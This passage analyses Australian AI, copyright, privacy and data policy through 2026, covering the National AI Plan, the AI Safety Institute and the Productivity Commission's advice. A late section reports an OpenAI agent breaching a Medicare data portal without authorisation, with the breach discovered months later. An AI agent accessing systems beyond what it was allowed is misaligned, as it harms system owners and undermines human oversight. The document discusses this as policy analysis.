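During the August roundtable, the ACTU's secretary, Sally McManus, announced a "breakthrough" with Farquhar on paying creators for training material. Chalmers was more cautious, saying only that people in the room had moved "a little bit closer together". On 26 October, the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a copyright exception. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she asked a reference group of creators and technology companies to consider three other changes: a paid collective licensing scheme, clearer rules for material made with AI, and a cheaper forum for small copyright claims.

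The Productivity Commission's final advice in December was to wait. It found that developers could already license books, music and news without much difficulty, and that large publishers were signing deals. The open web was harder. It has hundreds of millions of active sites, their owners are difficult to identify, and each site is worth almost nothing to a developer on its own. The Commission advised the government to monitor three things for three years:

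- whether a licensing market develops for open web material
- what AI does to creators' royalty income
- how overseas courts limit exceptions such as fair use, with more than 40 American cases against AI developers under way in May 2025.

If these matters were still unresolved, the government could then set up an independent review. The Commission was cautious mainly because an exception could stop licensing markets from developing and would be hard to reverse. Parliament could later repeal the law, but that would not undo the training of models already developed under it.

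The Commission and the government both opposed an exception in 2025, but for different reasons. Rowland rejected it because she believed creators should be paid. The Commission thought it was premature and said most of the problems with it might diminish over time. Three years is a long wait in AI, and companies may train their models elsewhere. Even so, the economic loss to Australia is probably small, because the Commission expected most of the economic benefit to come from using models rather than training them.

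### What the roundtable concluded

Chalmers convened the Economic Reform Roundtable at Parliament House from 19 to 21 August. Treasury's *Economic Reform Roundtable* (2025) lists its themes as productivity, economic resilience and the budget, so AI was one subject among many. According to Middleton's *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (2026), Steven Kennedy, the head of the prime minister's department, told participants that the government had tried to stop public servants using personal AI accounts for work, but said "we can't".

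Chalmers announced the results on the last evening, according to a second transcript on Treasury's site, *Press conference, Canberra* (2025). He named ten directions for reform on which he saw broad agreement, and the sixth was to make AI a national priority. Two of the actions he wanted quickly were about AI. Ayres would speed up the national AI capability plan, including principles for deciding which data centres were in the national interest, and the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, would release a plan for AI in the public service. Business groups and unions had also agreed on several recommendations about AI skills, but not on regulation.

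Chalmers then made the commitment he had avoided two weeks earlier, saying "We're going to do the work on that, the gap analysis of that". The analysis would determine whether existing legislation was enough or whether the government needed "one overarching bill". Chalmers was treating a single AI act as one of two possible results, whereas the Commission had proposed it only as a last resort.

Chalmers listed the gap analysis under further work, not among the quick actions, and did not set a deadline or say which minister would lead it. Treasury's February 2026 note, *Progress of Economic Reform Roundtable*, records that the government had released both AI plans by early December 2025, but the gap analysis is not among the ten actions it tracks. Alex Hawke, for the opposition, had already complained in *TIM AYRES’ EARLY CHRISTMAS PRESENT FOR THE UNIONS* that the Treasurer had promised a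 gap analysis in August and the National AI Plan did not include one.

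## From the National AI Plan to December 2026

On 2 December 2025 Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, released the National AI Plan and dropped the mandatory guardrails. MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) quotes their joint statement, in which they made established laws the "foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". The ministers also announced $29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute, which was to open in early 2026.

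In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a "major reversal". The description is fair, because in January 2024 the same government had concluded that voluntary commitments would not prevent harm in high-risk settings. Under the plan, the guardrails remained only as voluntary advice, which the government's National AI Centre had condensed into six "essential practices" for businesses.

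The plan leaves each agency and regulator responsible for AI in its own field. In *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on risk, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that regulators would report gaps in the law to the new institute, and that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed. The government was already considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. The 2024 deepfake offence applies to people who share such images, so restricting the apps would extend regulation to their suppliers. Such a restriction would be close to the AI-specific rules that the Productivity Commission wanted to keep as a last resort. The government had accepted the Commission's view that regulation should start with existing law, but had not promised to follow the rest of its method.

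### What the AI Safety Institute does

Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department. According to its *About us* page, it tests new AI models, helps regulators respond to harms and works on international governance. The government distinguishes "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built it, from "downstream" harms, which affect people when someone uses the model. For example, a model's ability to find security flaws is an upstream risk, and a theft that exploits one of them is a downstream harm.

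The institute has its own technical specialists and also draws on the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. Australia has also joined other countries in testing whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, leak data or assist with fraud and cyberattacks.

The institute advises, while regulators enforce the law and ministers propose changes to it. The institute works with leading AI companies under memorandums of understanding, which generally depend on goodwill, whereas the guardrails would have required developers to test their models and keep records that outsiders could check. The institute can still learn a great deal through cooperation, but it has less leverage over a company that does not want to cooperate.

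### The final report

The Commission sent Chalmers its final report on 10 December, eight days after the plan came out. The report was publicly released on 19 December, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*. Because the government no longer had a guardrails proposal, the Commission dropped its recommendation to pause it and welcomed the plan.

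The Productivity Commission named the guardrails, along with the EU AI Act, as examples of economy-wide regulation that would have to pass the last-resort test. So the government could still return to them if the gap analyses found harms that nothing else could deal with. The Commission also thought that an explicit commitment to the test would give firms more certainty than the plan did.

The Commission made bigger changes to its advice on data access. Its draft had proposed new, lighter "data pathways" to help people obtain data that businesses hold about them. These would have run alongside the Consumer Data Right, a scheme that lets customers tell their bank or energy company to share their data with an accredited business, such as a budgeting app. After studying retail and farming, the Commission found that firms in both sectors were already developing ways to share data because their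 customers wanted them. It abandoned the pathways because it decided that more rules could just as easily slow this work down as speed it up.

The Commission advised the government to repair the Consumer Data Right instead. Banks reported spending $1.5 billion to implement the scheme, partly because the government had issued more than 20 versions of its technical standards since mid-2020. The Commission wanted customers to be able to share data with other third parties, and businesses to be able to join more easily, within two years. It also wanted the scheme to include some government data, and later to be simplified so that it could suit other industries. It estimated that better data sharing could add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year to GDP. Those figures are for a mature data-sharing system, so they overstate what these repairs alone would achieve.

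#### A new privacy duty

The Commission's final advice on privacy went further than its draft. The Privacy Act has 13 Australian Privacy Principles, several of which tell organisations what procedures to follow, such as publishing a privacy policy or notifying people that they are collecting data. In August the Commission suggested that organisations could alternatively comply by meeting criteria based on outcomes. The Attorney-General's Department and CSIRO warned that multiple routes to compliance could make the law more complicated and harder to enforce. In December the Commission recommended a single duty to handle personal information in a way that is "fair and reasonable in the circumstances", and recommended phasing out the principles over about three years.

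Courts and the privacy regulator would consider whether a use of data was necessary, whether its benefits were proportionate to the effect on privacy, and whether the organisation had explained it clearly. Today, a retailer that sells customers' purchase histories may be able to defend the sale by pointing to a term deep inside a long privacy policy. Under the new duty, it would have to show that the sale was fair, and burying the term would count against it.

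The Commission had good evidence that privacy policies work badly. The average policy is 6,876 words long, and the competition regulator calculated that reading every policy a consumer encounters would take nearly 46 hours a month. The Commission put direct privacy costs at about $2 billion a year for the 10,000 largest firms covered, or $200,000 each. It also estimated that better use of data could be worth $13 billion a year, but acknowledged that privacy reform alone was unlikely to deliver the full amount.

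Mallesons supported the recommendations on AI regulation, the Consumer Data Right and digital financial reports, but objected to this one. The firm argued that businesses understand the existing principles from years of rulings, and would have to redesign their compliance systems around a duty no court had interpreted. It said multinational companies would face a law unlike those elsewhere, and that the change might make foreign regulators less willing to let data flow to Australia. It also expected the privacy regulator to reissue some form of the principles as guidance, which would leave businesses paying for the change and following much the same rules.

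The objection about uncertainty is strong, especially since the Commission had made the same argument against the guardrails. It had warned that new, untested, overarching regulations were more likely to raise uncertainty than lower it, and a general privacy duty would be all three. The Commission would answer that the duty replaces rules instead of adding to them, and that Australian courts already apply reasonableness in many areas of law. But its evidence of support is weaker than it first appears. It reported "clear support" for a fair and reasonable standard, then noted that those comments concerned a standard added to the existing principles.

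#### Digital financial reports

The advice on company accounts hardly changed. Listed companies and other "disclosing entities" would have to file their annual and half-yearly reports in a form that software can read, and would no longer have to submit paper or PDF copies. The final report specified the format, iXBRL, and left Treasury to set the timetable. Companies have been able to file this way voluntarily since 2010, but by June 2025 none had. Mallesons cites an estimate by Deloitte Access Economics that compulsory digital reports could add $7.7 billion a year to the economy after five years. The lack of voluntary filers suggests that the benefits go mainly to investors, regulators and other readers while companies bear the costs, which is a reasonable case for making digital filing compulsory.

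### How far the gap analyses had got

In its 2024–25 Budget the government set aside just under $40 million over five years for safe and responsible AI, including work to clarify existing laws. The money funded several gap analyses. By December 2025 the Commission counted three as complete.

| Review | State of the review | What was to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury, on consumer law | Published in October 2025. Found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for others, with minor points to clarify | Consultation with the states and territories, then changes "when appropriate" |
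| Therapeutic Goods Administration, on medicines and medical devices | Published in 2025. Found the law "largely appropriate" | Further consultation on changes during 2025 and 2026 |
| Health department, on healthcare | Complete according to the Commission, but still under way according to the National AI Plan | Unsettled in the plan |

Treasury and the medicines regulator had published their reviews, but neither had yet turned its findings into amendments. Changes to consumer law were delayed partly because the Commonwealth shares the scheme with the states and territories. The reviews still covered much less than the Commission wanted, which was most areas of civil and criminal law. The Reserve Bank and the financial regulator APRA were monitoring AI but had not announced public reviews.

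The Commission also wanted later reviews to be more specific than the medicines regulator's, which it had used as a model. The regulator had often concluded that a definition or duty needed further study. The Commission suggested that in such cases agencies should identify the risk they were trying to reduce, the kinds of change to consider and who was best placed to do the remaining work. Without those details, an agency can complete a gap analysis and still have much to do before it fixes the problems it found.

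### The May 2026 Budget

The Australian Government said in its *Productivity Package*, published with the Budget, that it was "making progress on 13 of 17 reform areas" from the Commission's five inquiries, and on most of the near-term recommendations addressed to it. The package did not list the 17 areas or identify the 13, and "making progress" can cover anything from a new law to early talks.

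The government offered up to $70 million for private-sector AI projects through an existing research programme, launched a website of practical guidance for organisations, and published its expectations of data centre developers. It had also signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and Microsoft. It repeated the National AI Plan's position on regulation, that existing legal frameworks would keep Australians safe with help from the AI Safety Institute.

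The Consumer Data Right measures follow the Commission's advice most closely. The government would explore letting taxpayers share data held by the tax office, the kind of government dataset the Commission had wanted to include. It would also run a pilot with industry to investigate whether the scheme could protect renters' personal information when they apply for a home. The government also promised to act on a review, led by Commissioner King, of the law on sharing government data.

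The package mentions neither the privacy duty nor digital financial reporting, and it gives no timetable for the remaining gap analyses. The privacy omission is easier to understand, because the Attorney-General was already working on a separate reform of the Privacy Act. Making digital financial reports compulsory was a narrower change in Chalmers' own portfolio, with an estimated benefit in the billions.

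The government repeated the Commission's estimate that AI could add $116 billion to GDP, but left out the Commission's warning about "considerable uncertainty". It separately claimed that its own reforms would cut regulatory costs by $10.2 billion a year. The largest saving it itemised, up to $6.9 billion, comes from faster environmental approvals, so most of the measurable gains in the package had little to do with AI.

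### Productivity forecasts and AI in 2026

Chalmers had become more pessimistic about productivity in the short run. In a March 2026 speech quoted in the Liberal Party's *Chalmers admits failure on productivity and living standards* (2026), he said Treasury now expected productivity growth to take about five years, rather than two, to return to its assumed long-run rate of 1.2% a year. The opposition called the speech a "stunning admission", although Chalmers had accepted the cut in that rate from 1.5% to 1.2% when Labor took office in 2022. The new information was the slower recovery. If growth started at zero and rose steadily to 1.2%, taking five years instead of two would leave output per hour almost 2% lower.

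In July Albanese gave a speech on AI, and his government began planning legislation on AI and data centres. Grattan (2026), in *AI’s opportunities and risks front and centre on Albanese government’s agenda*, presented AI as a possible answer to the slow progress on productivity since the election. New legislation would depart from the December plan, which observers had read as "light touch" and as reflecting Chalmers' position, according to the business site Switzer. A data centre law need not conflict with the Commission's advice, though, because rules on power and water use can apply to a data centre whether or not it is used for AI.

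Chalmers continued to talk mainly about growth. Cyber Daily's *Aussie Treasurer outlines government goals with AI* (2026) reported in July that he expected AI to lift productivity and so help lower interest rates. The reasoning is that if firms can produce more without extra workers, spending can grow with less pressure on prices, and the Reserve Bank has less reason to keep rates high. The timing is less certain, because firms have to spend heavily on computing before they see the gains, and that spending can push prices up.

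In an article that Treasury (2026) published on 1 September, Chalmers drew on a new analysis by his department that called AI the first "substantive, credible global productivity growth accelerant" in almost two decades. Treasury nevertheless kept its 1.2% assumption. About two-thirds of firms were using AI in some form, but fewer than one in ten used it significantly. Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* traces these adoption figures to Reserve Bank data from late 2025. Although most of a year old, they show how far adoption still had to go to produce the gain the Commission had estimated.

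According to *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?* (Grattan 2026), Treasury found that AI had had limited effects on jobs so far but expected them to accelerate unevenly across industries. An analysis carried by Switzer found that between November 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. Some of that difference may have other causes, such as growing demand for care workers, so the researchers also compared occupations with their trends before ChatGPT. They found that employment was about 2% lower in an occupation with exposure one standard deviation above average. This effect is small and mostly predates the more capable agents of 2026.

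#### The Intergenerational Report

Treasury used the September analysis in the AI chapter of its new Intergenerational Report, which Chalmers launched later that month. In The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026), Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the numbers did not match the government's language. He wrote that both Treasury and the Commission expected enough from AI to "roughly maintain the status quo". Yet companies were spending trillions of dollars trying to build machines at least as capable as human experts, which could be copied without limit and might cost much less than people.

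The arithmetic supports him. Growth of 1.2% a year adds up to almost 13% over a decade, and the Commission estimates that AI will contribute 4.3%, about a third of that. If both figures are right, AI will mostly make up for weak growth elsewhere, and Australians will get richer at a rate that Treasury already considered disappointing. That is hard to reconcile with Chalmers' statement in September, reported in Information Age's *Treasurer* (2026), that AI could be the "biggest economic transformation in our lifetime".

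Treasury has good reason to be cautious, because a government that budgets for a boom will be short of revenue if the boom does not come. But a single central assumption leaves out the possibility Browne raises, that AI systems come to do most of the work that skilled people do. The effects on wages, tax revenue and employment would then be far outside the range that either body has modelled. Browne's criticism is a reason both to model that case and to tone down the speeches.

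### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By November the government was considering tougher measures.

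The breach is a hard case for the policy of relying on existing law. The law already deals with people who deliberately access a computer system without authorisation, but it is less clear who is responsible when an AI agent does so without being told to. In its final report, the Productivity Commission had already asked whether the law might treat an AI model as a person's "agent", and whether the opacity of these systems would make it harder to prove what caused a harm. It left both questions to future gap analyses.

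The delay is a separate problem, which Parliament could address more simply by requiring any company whose software breaks into a government system to report it within a few days, however the software works. That would extend existing law in the technology-neutral way the Commission prefers. Requiring developers to test their agents before release, monitor them and make sure that a person can stop them would be AI-specific and would revive parts of the guardrails. The breach strengthens the case for this requirement, because a reporting rule applies only after an agent has broken in.

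The December plan had left major AI incidents to the government's general crisis framework and committed the government to considering how AI harms fitted into it. The government can use that framework to coordinate a response only after someone has told it about an incident.

### Chalmers' request for new policies

In his September article, Chalmers called the government's programme "the broadest productivity agenda since the 1990s". Two months later, he had asked officials in Treasury's structural reform branch to develop new productivity policies for the mid-year budget update, due in December, according to a report in *The Australian* cited in MacroBusiness' *Jim Chalmers pretends to care about productivity growth* (2026). The MacroBusiness article doubts his sincerity, but asking for new policies is weak evidence of indifference. Treasurers routinely ask for options before a budget update,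 and many are not adopted.
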